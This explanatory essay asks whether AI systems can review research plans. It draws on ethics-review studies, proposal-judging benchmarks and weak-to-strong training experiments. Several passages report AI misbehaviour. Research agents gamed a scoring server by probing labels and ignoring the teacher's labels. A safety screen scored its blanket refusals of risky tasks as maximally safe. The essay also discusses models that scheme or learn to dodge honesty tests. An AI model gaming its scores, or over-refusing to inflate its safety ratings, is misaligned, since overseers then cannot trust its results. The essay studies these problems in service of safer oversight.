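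Stanford's experience is weaker evidence that a mixed panel can find technical flaws. Panel members raised questions about method or scientific merit on only two of the 35 small projects. The grant programme had already reviewed the science, so the panel may have left such questions to others. A medical researcher also complained that the panel hadn't helped with the hardest part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

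### Reviewing the finished paper

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, reviews ethics at the point of publication. Technical reviewers flag papers that worry them, and ethics reviewers then examine those papers. The people who first decide whether a paper raises an ethical question therefore understand the methods but may know little about ethics.

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions that year. The conference had recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned them to papers by expertise, but the mix of expertise didn't match the concerns in the papers. Ninety-two reviewers knew about bias and fairness, a concern in 34 papers, while only 13 knew about legal compliance, a concern in 28.

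Whether a paper got a flag depended a great deal on who read it. Two separate committees reviewed 882 of the submissions. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers received flags from both. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), so the flags were not entirely random. The ethics reviewers also disagreed about whether there was an ethical issue in roughly a quarter of the papers that two of them reviewed.

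Some of the trouble came from lack of time and poor communication. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS didn't have to read whole papers, but they found it hard to judge papers without doing so, and they had little time. The 2022 form gave technical reviewers no space to explain why they had flagged a paper. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 419 flagged papers in the main track, 103 of which had no apparent ethical problem. In 2023 the organisers required main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern when they flagged a paper. NeurIPS reported that 502 of 13,321 submissions were flagged that year and that 396 people volunteered as ethics reviewers.

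Even a correct flag may change little, because the research is usually finished by then. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied papers that had received ethics flags at ICLR, another large AI conference, and had then been rejected or withdrawn. They found later public versions of 446 of these papers and compared them with the submissions. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for example by removing identifying details or adding safety tests.

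Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. The study would miss any project that researchers abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of review. Some authors dismissed their critics for misunderstanding the work, and better-informed reviewers might have persuaded them. But even a reviewer with perfect knowledge would have seen the paper only after the experiments were done, and would have had no influence once the conference rejected it.

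### What carries over to AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could ease the shortage of time by reading every submission in full. It would also have some knowledge of many more fields than a five-member board, though its judgement might be poor. The people who set it up would still decide what it could consider. If a company told it to consider only harm to research participants, it would pass the honesty plan regardless of its knowledge of honesty tests.

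Under the federal rule on long-range effects, IRBs don't have to forecast how a discovery will be used. Changing that rule would be easy, but it would make the reviewer's job much harder. Reviewers would then have to make those forecasts, which for an AI research plan depend on technical details that the designer understands better, so a wider remit can increase the expertise gap.

Replacing people with AI wouldn't remove the designer's incentive to look for a lenient reviewer either. Gale and colleagues advise British researchers who think a refusal unjustified to defend their plan in writing and, if that fails, to apply to another committee. If each committee independently had a one-in-four chance of refusing, as their trial suggests, only one plan in 16 would fail twice. A company could submit a plan to an AI reviewer hundreds of times, rewording it slightly each time, at almost no cost.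 Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. A company could likewise record every refusal and show it to the next reviewer.

An AI reviewer may also be as bad as Harter's overconfident colleagues at noticing what it doesn't know. Emory's form partly addresses this problem, because certain answers send a study to an expert even if no board member feels unqualified to judge it. A developer could set similar triggers for an AI reviewer, such as any plan that uses a test score as a training reward. But the designer would still fill in the form, and the Minnesota board went wrong while relying on the researchers' own description of their work.

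## How well do AI systems judge research plans now?

Most tests of AI systems as ethics reviewers check whether a model notices what a human reviewer would. The simplest tests cover paperwork. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* (2025) used 32 standard questions to test whether three models could tell if the participant information sheets in six clinical trial applications met the standards of Britain's Health Research Authority. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate and the fastest, taking about seven minutes, while Microsoft Copilot took 23.

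In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether two OpenAI models could extract the main facts from Japanese clinical trial documents. In ten runs, GPT-4o summarised the research design correctly every time and the objectives and background eight times. The older GPT-4 got the objectives and background fully right only three times. With detailed instructions, GPT-4o consistently listed the two benefits to participants that the protocol described. With a plain prompt, it listed between three and eight. A reviewer who overcounts benefits may accept unjustified risks. Only one person checked the answers, and the study didn't test whether the models could judge if a risk was acceptable.

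Models have done fairly well at spotting ethical issues in short cases. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) cites an early study in which four language models read seven case studies. Each model noticed several ethical issues, but there were also important omissions.

### Two ethicists and ten model reports

In *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, Walsh and Mustafaraj (2025) compared models' and people's ethical reviews of a real proposal. A research group planned to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products online, and study how the language in them had changed since 2020. Two trained ethicists reviewed the proposal independently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since superseded, each reviewed it five times under nearly the same instructions.

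One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten, but they had only three in common: bias in the data, privacy and the vulnerability of the children. All ten model reports raised those three. Every report therefore shared at least as many issues with each ethicist as the ethicists shared with each other. Some of this agreement may have come from the instructions, which suggested headings such as privacy, consent and vulnerable groups to both the people and the models.

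The models did less well on the most technical issue raised, whether the proposed methods could answer the research question. One of the ethicists brought it up, and it appeared in two of the five Claude reports but none of the GPT-4o reports. One ethicist also asked whether the study counted as research on human subjects. That question appeared in none of the models' reports, although the ethics board in the Linux case had based its decision on it.

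The number of issues a model raises may be a poor measure of a proposal's problems. Both models raised between six and nine issues each time, most often eight, and Hey and colleagues suspect this reflects the usual length of a model's answer. If so, a model might also find eight issues in a harmless plan, and its list wouldn't help a committee decide which plans to stop. The study covered only one proposal, which the university's board had approved, and nobody had planted a serious flaw in it for the reviewers to find.

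Other studies have tested how well models judge the quality of research. In *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology*, six physicians and ten models rated 11 proposals, one written by a person and ten by the models, without knowing who had written each. The physicians and the models agreed on which model's proposal was the most comprehensive and which was the least. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed closely with one another about research abstracts but only moderately with human experts. Their ratings were much less reliable on subjective criteria. A committee that consulted three models might therefore take their agreement as confirmation when all three had made the same error.

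### A model trained on one board's decisions

Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose building models for particular review boards. Developers would train an existing model further on a board's past questions, discussions and decisions, and let it look up local rules as it worked. The model could check whether applications were complete and give a preliminary analysis, while people would still make the difficult judgements and the final decisions. In an interview about *Chat-IRB?*, one of the researchers suggests that the model could prompt a board to reconsider or explain a decision that departs from precedent.

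This might make a board more consistent, but it could also lead the board to repeat its mistakes. *EthicAlly* warns that a model trained on a committee's decisions could pick up its biases, such as a bias against interview-based research. The model could learn the committee's technical blind spots in the same way. If a board had always approved AI studies without asking how the training reward worked, the model would have no examples of that question to learn from. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also worry that board members will think less carefully about a proposal if they believe the model has already done most of the work. They call for pilot studies to test whether the idea works.

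### An ethical reviewer that edits the paper

*SafeScientist* (2025) comes closer to the case of an AI reviewer overseeing AI designers. In this system, AI agents discuss a research task, choose an idea, use simulated laboratory tools and write a paper. Separate safeguards screen the initial request, monitor the discussion and check how the agents use tools. A component called the ethical reviewer acts only after the paper is drafted, when it is too late to stop the research. It compares the draft with norms from the ethics guidelines of two AI conferences, ACL and NeurIPS, and the system revises the draft to fit them.

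The developers tested the ethical reviewer on 20 tasks in each of six scientific fields. The revised papers scored 44.4% higher for ethics than the drafts on the developers' own rubric. Some of that gain could come from better wording, since rewording the paper is also how human authors often respond to an ethics flag. GPT-4o assigned the system's safety scores, using a prompt similar in design to the ethical reviewer's. Because GPT-4o also runs the agents by default, it may give higher scores to the kind of text it tends to write.

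The paper's main result is a 35% improvement in safety over earlier AI research systems. On 20 risky biology tasks, the average safety score rose from 2.45 to 3.30 out of 5 even when the system accepted every request. When it also screened requests, the score rose to 4.83. But the screen refused 18 of the 20 tasks, and the developers gave each refusal a full 5. The two papers that the system did write must have averaged about (20 × 4.83 − 18 × 5) / 2 = 3.3, so they were no safer than papers written without the screen. Because the developers chose every task for its risks, the result doesn't show how many harmless plans the screen would refuse.

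Another experiment is closer to reviewing a plan. The developers added a "defender" agent to argue for safety while the other agents were still choosing an idea. It made little difference in the opening discussion. The average score rose from 2.31 to 2.54 in biology and stayed at 2.61 in medicine. But when the defender spoke directly to the agent that wrote up the final idea, scores rose to about 4 in all six fields. If these scores mean what they seem to, a reviewer can strongly influence a plan just before it becomes final.

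Technical safety improved less. Each simulated tool came with definite rules about dangerous settings, and the developers counted how often the agents followed them. Even though the tool monitor had been given these rules, about half of the uses were still unsafe. It raised the share of safe uses from 43% to 50% with a well-meaning user and from 6% to 48% with a malicious one.

### Choosing the better of two safety proposals

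*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI systems can judge technical proposals, specifically plans for AI safety research. Judging proposals is part of what AI researchers call research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have led to these proposals and then wrote 135 new proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the new proposals. Four of them scored each one from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

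Before their discussions, when one researcher preferred a certain proposal, another agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, overall agreement was still only 49%. But when a researcher felt strongly confident after a discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed 68% of the time, compared with 59% when the strong confidence came before a discussion. Averaging the partners' original scores didn't improve agreement, so the discussion seems to have added something.

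Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used Claude Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. A careful AI reviewer with a wide knowledge of the literature could help with both. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and another 21% came from different views about how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. More knowledge might eventually settle the disagreements about facts, but it wouldn't settle how much weight each of those qualities should get.

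For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after a discussion. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. In a shorter account of the work, they also report a figure of 83%, based on the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

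The best of the 19 models in the main test, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so nearly all of these models could have been guessing. If 19 models all guessed independently, the highest score would be about 60% on average, which is what Fable 5 scored.

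Some signs suggest that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a version of the test where it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both versions. Fable 5 also scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, when it could see the questions.

It did much worse on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, scoring 31%. The instructions told both the reviewers and the models to judge the quality of each proposal, not how well it answered the question, but 42% of the models' explanations for these pairs relied mainly on fit with the question. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points. A reviewer with this habit might rate the honesty plan from earlier sections too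 highly, because rewarding a model for passing an honesty test sounds like a direct answer to the problem of dishonest models.

The models' answers also changed when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the proposals. For some models, the estimated chance that a proposal was the better one shifted by as much as 25 percentage points. This error is easy to reduce by asking once in each order and averaging the two answers, as Baig and colleagues did before scoring them.

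Some models seem to have relevant knowledge that they don't use when choosing between proposals. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the models' answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51). But the models' own preferences had little to do with these answers. They preferred whichever proposal they judged more important, and those judgments barely matched the researchers' choices.

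Examples of the researchers' earlier judgements helped some models but not others. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. These shortcuts might help a model predict that researcher's next score without making it better at judging research.

### How much weight can 92 pairs bear?

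A few of the ten researchers supplied most of the 92 labels, including one who supplied 38, and the group may not be typical of the field. Four proposals also appear in ten pairs each, so an unusual opinion about one of them could affect many answers. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, estimated human agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, a much smaller gap than in the full test.

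Small changes in the instructions also affect the scores. In the main test, the models had to predict what a particular researcher would think. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own opinions instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5's stayed at 60%. The scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking the models. They also cover only models released up to July 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, including Opus 5.5, so 60% may already be out of date.

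Human experts can find such proposals hard to judge too. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the first selection round for the fellowship programme, without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that an AI system had written them. But Baig and colleagues had picked these two from 40, so the result doesn't show how good a typical AI proposal was.

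### Designing experiments with a score to aim at

AI systems look much more capable when they can run experiments and see the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. Each model proposed experiments in words but couldn't write the code for them. A separate AI agent, the same in every run, ran them and reported the results. The model then decided what to try next.

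Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. They measured how much computing time a model needed to match an expert's result:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score

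If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the multiplier would be 2. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Opus 5, then converted the results into multipliers relative to experts.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied so much between problems. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems, but its multiplier fell only to 2.25 when Jaffe and Sherburn compared everyone on the other seven. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

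The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was entirely new to the literature in any of the 540 model solutions they examined, or in any of the experts' solutions.

The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest human participants first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment to check a gain. An ethics reviewer with the same weakness might approve a project because of a pilot study that succeeded by luck.

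Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found similar strengths in simulated chemistry. Each AI agent had five rounds of experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms explained a reaction. After each round, it saw how well every mechanism fitted the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came last on TASTE, did best of the ten agents and beat two standard methods for choosing experiments. Weaker agents could often identify plausible explanations but were less good at predicting what would distinguish them, and perhaps at designing experiments to do so.

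### Why good experimenters may be poor reviewers

Opus 5 shows the same contrast as Gemini 3.1 Pro. On four of the TasteVal problems, it had a multiplier of 1.12, about level with the best experts, but it was close to guessing in the main TASTE test. This is partly because TasteVal gives quick, measurable feedback, so a model with a bad idea sees a low score and can try something else. On TASTE, the model reads two proposals once and has to choose between them. Ethics reviewers usually have to judge plans without such feedback too.

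Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the feedback mattered by hiding the scoring method on four problems. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06, though neither fall was statistically significant with so few problems. The comparison with experts was also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores. Opus 5 still responded sensibly, usually by guessing what the hidden test would contain and building its own test from public data.

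Another experiment in TasteVal is closer to what a reviewer does. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier experiments from the same run, and asked them to predict the scores. Some error is unavoidable, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. The best models' error was about halfway between this minimum and the error from always predicting the previous score. At the current rate of progress, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Predicting the wider effects of a research plan is harder, since there may be no similar results to learn from and no agreed way to score the prediction.

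The tests also define success differently. TasteVal checks what happened when the agent ran the experiments. TASTE checks whether a model agrees with experts, who may be wrong. An agreement rate of 77% doesn't show how often the experts are right. Two experts who each chose the better proposal 87% of the time and made independent mistakes would agree on about 77% of pairs (0.87² + 0.13²). Experts who shared a mistaken theory could agree just as often and be wrong about most of the pairs.

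A model with better judgement than the experts would sometimes disagree with them and lose marks for it, but this probably can't explain scores near 50%. For a model with nearly perfect judgement to score that low, the experts' preferences would have to be almost unrelated to the quality of the proposals. A better test would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and see which produced more useful research, but this would be slow and expensive. People might also disagree about which results were more useful.

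TASTE also doesn't test ethical judgement, because the researchers judged only which proposal was the stronger research project, and a strong project can still be dangerous. A model with poor values could score well on TASTE, and a model that notices every privacy problem in the Sephora proposal could still be unable to tell whether an honesty test measures honesty.

### What a reviewer who is right 60% of the time would approve

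An example shows how much these differences in accuracy could matter. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 research plans, ten of them harmful, and is equally accurate on harmful and harmless plans. If the reviewer is right 60% of the time, they will on average approve four harmful plans and 54 harmless ones. Four of the 58 approved plans, or 6.9%, are then harmful.

If a fraction *q* of plans are harmful and the reviewer is right with probability *a*, the harmful share of approved plans is *q*(1 − *a*) / (*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*a*). The table gives average results for four levels of accuracy when *q* is 0.1.

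| Reviewer is right | Harmful plans approved | Harmless plans approved | Harmless plans blocked | Harmful share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 45 | 45 | 10% |
| 60% | 4 | 54 | 36 | 6.9% |
| 77% | 2.3 | 69.3 | 20.7 | 3.2% |
| 92% | 0.8 | 82.8 | 7.2 | 1.0% |

A reviewer who tosses a coin blocks half of the harmless plans and still leaves 10% of approved plans harmful, the same as with no review. Raising accuracy from 60% to 77% cuts the harmful share of approved plans by more than half. At 77%, about one in 31 approved plans would still be harmful, which might be tolerable for minor harms but not for catastrophic ones.

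The 60% and 77% come from TASTE and are used only to give a sense of scale. Choosing the better of two proposals is a different task from deciding whether one plan is harmful, and nobody has shown that a model would be equally accurate at both. Real reviewers are also unlikely to be equally accurate on harmful and harmless plans. A strict reviewer might stop nine of the ten harmful plans but also block half of the harmless ones. Only 2.2% of the plans it approved would be harmful, a smaller share than with the 77% reviewer, but it would block 45 harmless plans instead of about 21. Anyone choosing an AI reviewer would therefore need to know both of its error rates, which would require testing it on harmless plans as well as plans with known, serious flaws.

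## Can judgement trained on easy cases carry over to hard ones?

Most of the AI reviewers in the last section worked from instructions alone. Training could improve them, but it normally requires correctly labelled examples, and nobody can reliably label the hardest research plans. Researchers have tried two ways round this. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a model learns from a less capable supervisor's labels, mistakes included, and ends up better than the supervisor. In easy-to-hard generalisation, a model learns only from cases that people can label correctly, and the skill extends to harder ones.

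To train an AI reviewer, an ethics board could label every technical plan in its files as best it can, or use only the plans it understood.

### A weak teacher with a strong student

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built a small-scale version of people supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. A small model played the part of the people. They trained it on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples, and it got some of them wrong. They trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling, the best it could be expected to do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

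PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it already has many abilities before the teacher trains it. A model that can write complicated code can probably tell, to some extent, whether code follows the user's instructions. The teacher's labels only have to show which ability to use, and rough labels may be enough.

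On 22 language tasks, including some on ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a model about as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. Students recovered less on chess puzzles, and almost nothing when their teachers were the weakest. They did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10%. This task is the closest to a reviewer's work because it calls for an overall judgement of quality.

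The students also picked up their teachers' mistakes, agreeing with the teacher more often than the teacher was right. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned the teacher's errors. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct answers. A company that trained an AI reviewer on a board's verdicts would have the same difficulty knowing when to stop, and longer training might only teach the reviewer more of the board's mistakes.

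*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) presents a theory in which the student's gain over its teacher roughly equals the extent of their disagreement. Suppose a trained reviewer giving yes-or-no verdicts disagrees with its board on 20 of every 100 plans and is right on 17 of them. It is then 14 percentage points more accurate than the board (17 − 3). But the board can't tell which three disagreements are the reviewer's mistakes, and if it insists on its own verdict each time, it loses the whole gain.

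Burns and colleagues list two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, so it already had the ability that the experiment tried to bring out. The same is probably true of ordinary moral judgement, but it is less likely to be true of judging the effects of a training method that nobody has used before. Second, a future model will be very good at predicting human behaviour, so it may easily predict what its supervisors would say and repeat it, including their errors.

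### Nine AI agents work on the problem

By 2026 AI agents were doing this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR for a pair of small open models. The models' task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score.

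Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours and costing about $18,000.

One of their methods, which scored 0.75, checks the teacher's labels against the strong model's internal representations of the examples. If examples with similar representations mostly share a label, that label is more likely to be correct. The method trains the student on the half of the examples that do best on this and similar checks. A board could do something comparable by setting aside verdicts that differ from those it gave on similar plans. This would remove careless errors but keep any the board made consistently.

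The 0.97 probably overstates the agents' success, because they could submit as often as they liked and so were in effect choosing methods by their test scores. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking mathematics and 0.47 in checking code, about double the human baseline for code. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the code results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect their way of getting the model's opinions was too crude, and they tested only one idea.

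The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it used that answer and ignored the teacher. Some worked out the right labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results.

Anthropic suggests that the agents may make up for a lack of research taste by testing a large number of ideas. That could help designers, who can try many ideas and keep the best, but not a reviewer who has one plan to approve or reject.

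### From easy mathematics to hard mathematics

Training on easy cases avoids the problem of the unreliable teacher, because the labels are right. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training carries over to hard cases, using competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained an evaluator on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 to judge whether each step and each final answer was correct. It then scored candidate solutions to problems at all five levels, although its training had included no worked solutions from levels 4 and 5.

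The evaluator was useful on the hard problems too. A model trained only on easy problems got 43% to 46% of a mixed test right by producing 256 solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. The best system reached 52.5% by producing 1,024 solutions and using the evaluator's scores to choose between them. Some of that gain could come from the extra solutions, but Sun and colleagues also found an improvement with the same number of solutions, especially on hard problems. In another experiment, a model trained using the evaluator's scores did better than one trained on the correct final answers to every problem, including the hard ones.

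This supports the idea that checking carries over more readily than solving does, and suggests a reason. A hard mathematics problem usually takes more steps than an easy one, but many of the steps are of the same kind, so an evaluator that can recognise a bad step in an easy solution can often recognise one in a hard solution.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) asked how much is lost by training on easy data when the test is hard. Its measure resembles the PGR:

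supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

The measure compares a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, on hard data or not at all. If an untrained model gets 40% of the hard questions right, training on hard data raises that to 60% and training on easy data raises it to 56%, easy training achieves 0.8 of the gain from hard training. Across four sets of school, university and general-knowledge questions, the figure was usually between 0.7 and 1. Easy data could be the better choice, because people can collect more of it for the same money and label it with fewer mistakes. But performance may start to fall when the test questions are much harder than the training questions.

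The coding task in the 2026 work by Wen and colleagues also trained on easier problems than some of those it tested. The training problems were easy to medium, and part of the test used problems rated from medium-hard to very hard. The agents' best method recovered about half the gap in coding and nearly all of it in mathematics, though other differences between the two tasks may explain this.

These results suggest that an ethics board would do better to train on the plans it has understood and leave out its guesses about the rest. They are weaker evidence of how far that training would carry over, because research plans aren't graded for difficulty from 1 to 5, and a hard plan may call for a kind of step that no easy plan contains. A reviewer could learn from a hundred questionnaire studies to look for missing consent and poor data security, but those studies wouldn't teach it to ask whether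 an AI model could raise its honesty score by dodging questions.

### Training on science's past verdicts

A more direct approach is to train models on judgements that scientists have already made. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to collect about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had been cited much more than the other. They trained a model to read the two titles and abstracts, reason about them and choose one, rewarding it when it chose the more cited paper. In testing, they showed the model each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

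The largest of the newer models, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 achieved without special training. The training data ended in 2024, and the model did just as well on papers from 2025 (83.1%). It also improved from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which papers got higher scores from peer reviewers at ICLR, the machine-learning conference.

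Tong and colleagues also trained versions on computer science papers alone, to see whether the skill transferred to other fields. The table shows how two models did in the fields left out, compared with versions trained on every field.

| Model and test field | No training | Computer science only | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
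| Qwen3-30B, other fields | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 73.5% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, physics | 60.3% | 79.1% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, other fields | 60.1% | 78.9% | 78.4% |

Training on computer science alone gave Qwen3-30B about 35% of the full benefit in mathematics, 39% in physics and 54% in the other fields. The older Qwen2.5-32B got all or nearly all of the benefit. Qwen3-30B's skill may have been less general because it uses only about three billion parameters on each word, while Qwen2.5-32B uses all 32 billion. Some of the improvement in both models may also have come from learning to ignore the order of the papers, which would help in any field.

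Transfer was weaker in the social sciences. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to read a short research pitch and predict whether the finished paper had appeared in a journal of the top, second, third or bottom tier. In each of eight fields, a model trained on that field beat the 25% expected from guessing, with accuracy ranging from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best model scored 59.2%, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of a panel drawn from 48 journal editors and board members, and an average of 31.1% for eleven leading AI models.

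Gong and colleagues tested the management-trained models on pitches from the other seven fields, and the best averaged only 37.9%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no such training, averaged 34.3% across the eight fields. Larger models kept more of their skill than smaller ones.

The age of the training data also mattered. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on papers from after June 2025, while the same model trained on recent papers scored 58.3%. The model trained on older papers predicted the top tier about 50% too often, because journals had since become harder to get into. An ethics reviewer trained on old decisions could have a similar problem if a risk that a board accepted in 2020 is no longer acceptable, or if the technology has made an old precaution useless.

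Gong and colleagues found that the models were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. On the tenth of cases where the models were most confident, they averaged 94.6% accuracy. In management, the experts' confidence didn't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. A board could let a model handle its most confident cases and send the rest to people. But the study measured confidence within the field each model had trained on, and a reviewer most needs to know when it might be wrong outside that field.

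These models did learn something about how scientists judge each other's work, but much of it has little to do with whether a plan is safe. Citations partly measure popularity, and a dangerous paper can be highly cited. Gong and colleagues also removed the methods from every pitch so that the models would judge only the idea, but the danger in the honesty plan is in its methods.

More knowledge may not supply the missing judgement either. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research ideas from six AI models with those that human researchers published in 2026. The two models that finished training before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than the four that may have seen the papers in training. In blind review, the AI proposals scored 20 points lower than the papers on expected success but only four points lower on presentation. A reviewer who judged those proposals by how well they read would miss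 most of the difference. The experiment tested which ideas models propose, so a model that did badly on it might still be better at judging other people's ideas.

### Handing over work that nobody can check

If skill does carry over from easy cases, people might be able to rely on an AI system for research they can't evaluate. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer argued in his 2025 proposal *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* that people can train AI systems to do such research. Bowkis and colleagues drew on this proposal, among other plans, for their picture of automated alignment research.

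Doctoral training is a human parallel. A supervisor marks a student's early work, and some years later the student does research that the supervisor can't follow. The habits the supervisor taught, such as looking for errors and admitting doubt, still work on problems the supervisor never saw. The parallel is weakest on motives, because most students who have learned to check their work keep doing so when nobody is marking it, whereas an AI system may have learned to check only what the marker looks at.

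Anthropic hopes to use weak-to-strong methods for the same purpose. If the agents found methods that worked well in many areas, researchers could use those methods to train AI systems to evaluate fuzzier skills, such as Claude's ability to plan a research project. Jan Leike, a co-author of the work with Wen, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that fuzzy tasks such as research taste might become the bottleneck. By then, Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code.

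Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026) sets out what must be true before people can safely let AI systems run safety research and make the important decisions about it. The systems must not be scheming, meaning secretly working towards their own goals. They must also be trying to do the job well on huge, open-ended tasks far from anything people could check in training. And they must be able to do it, which includes being good at messy conceptual work, foreseeing safety problems and making decisions with poor or no feedback.

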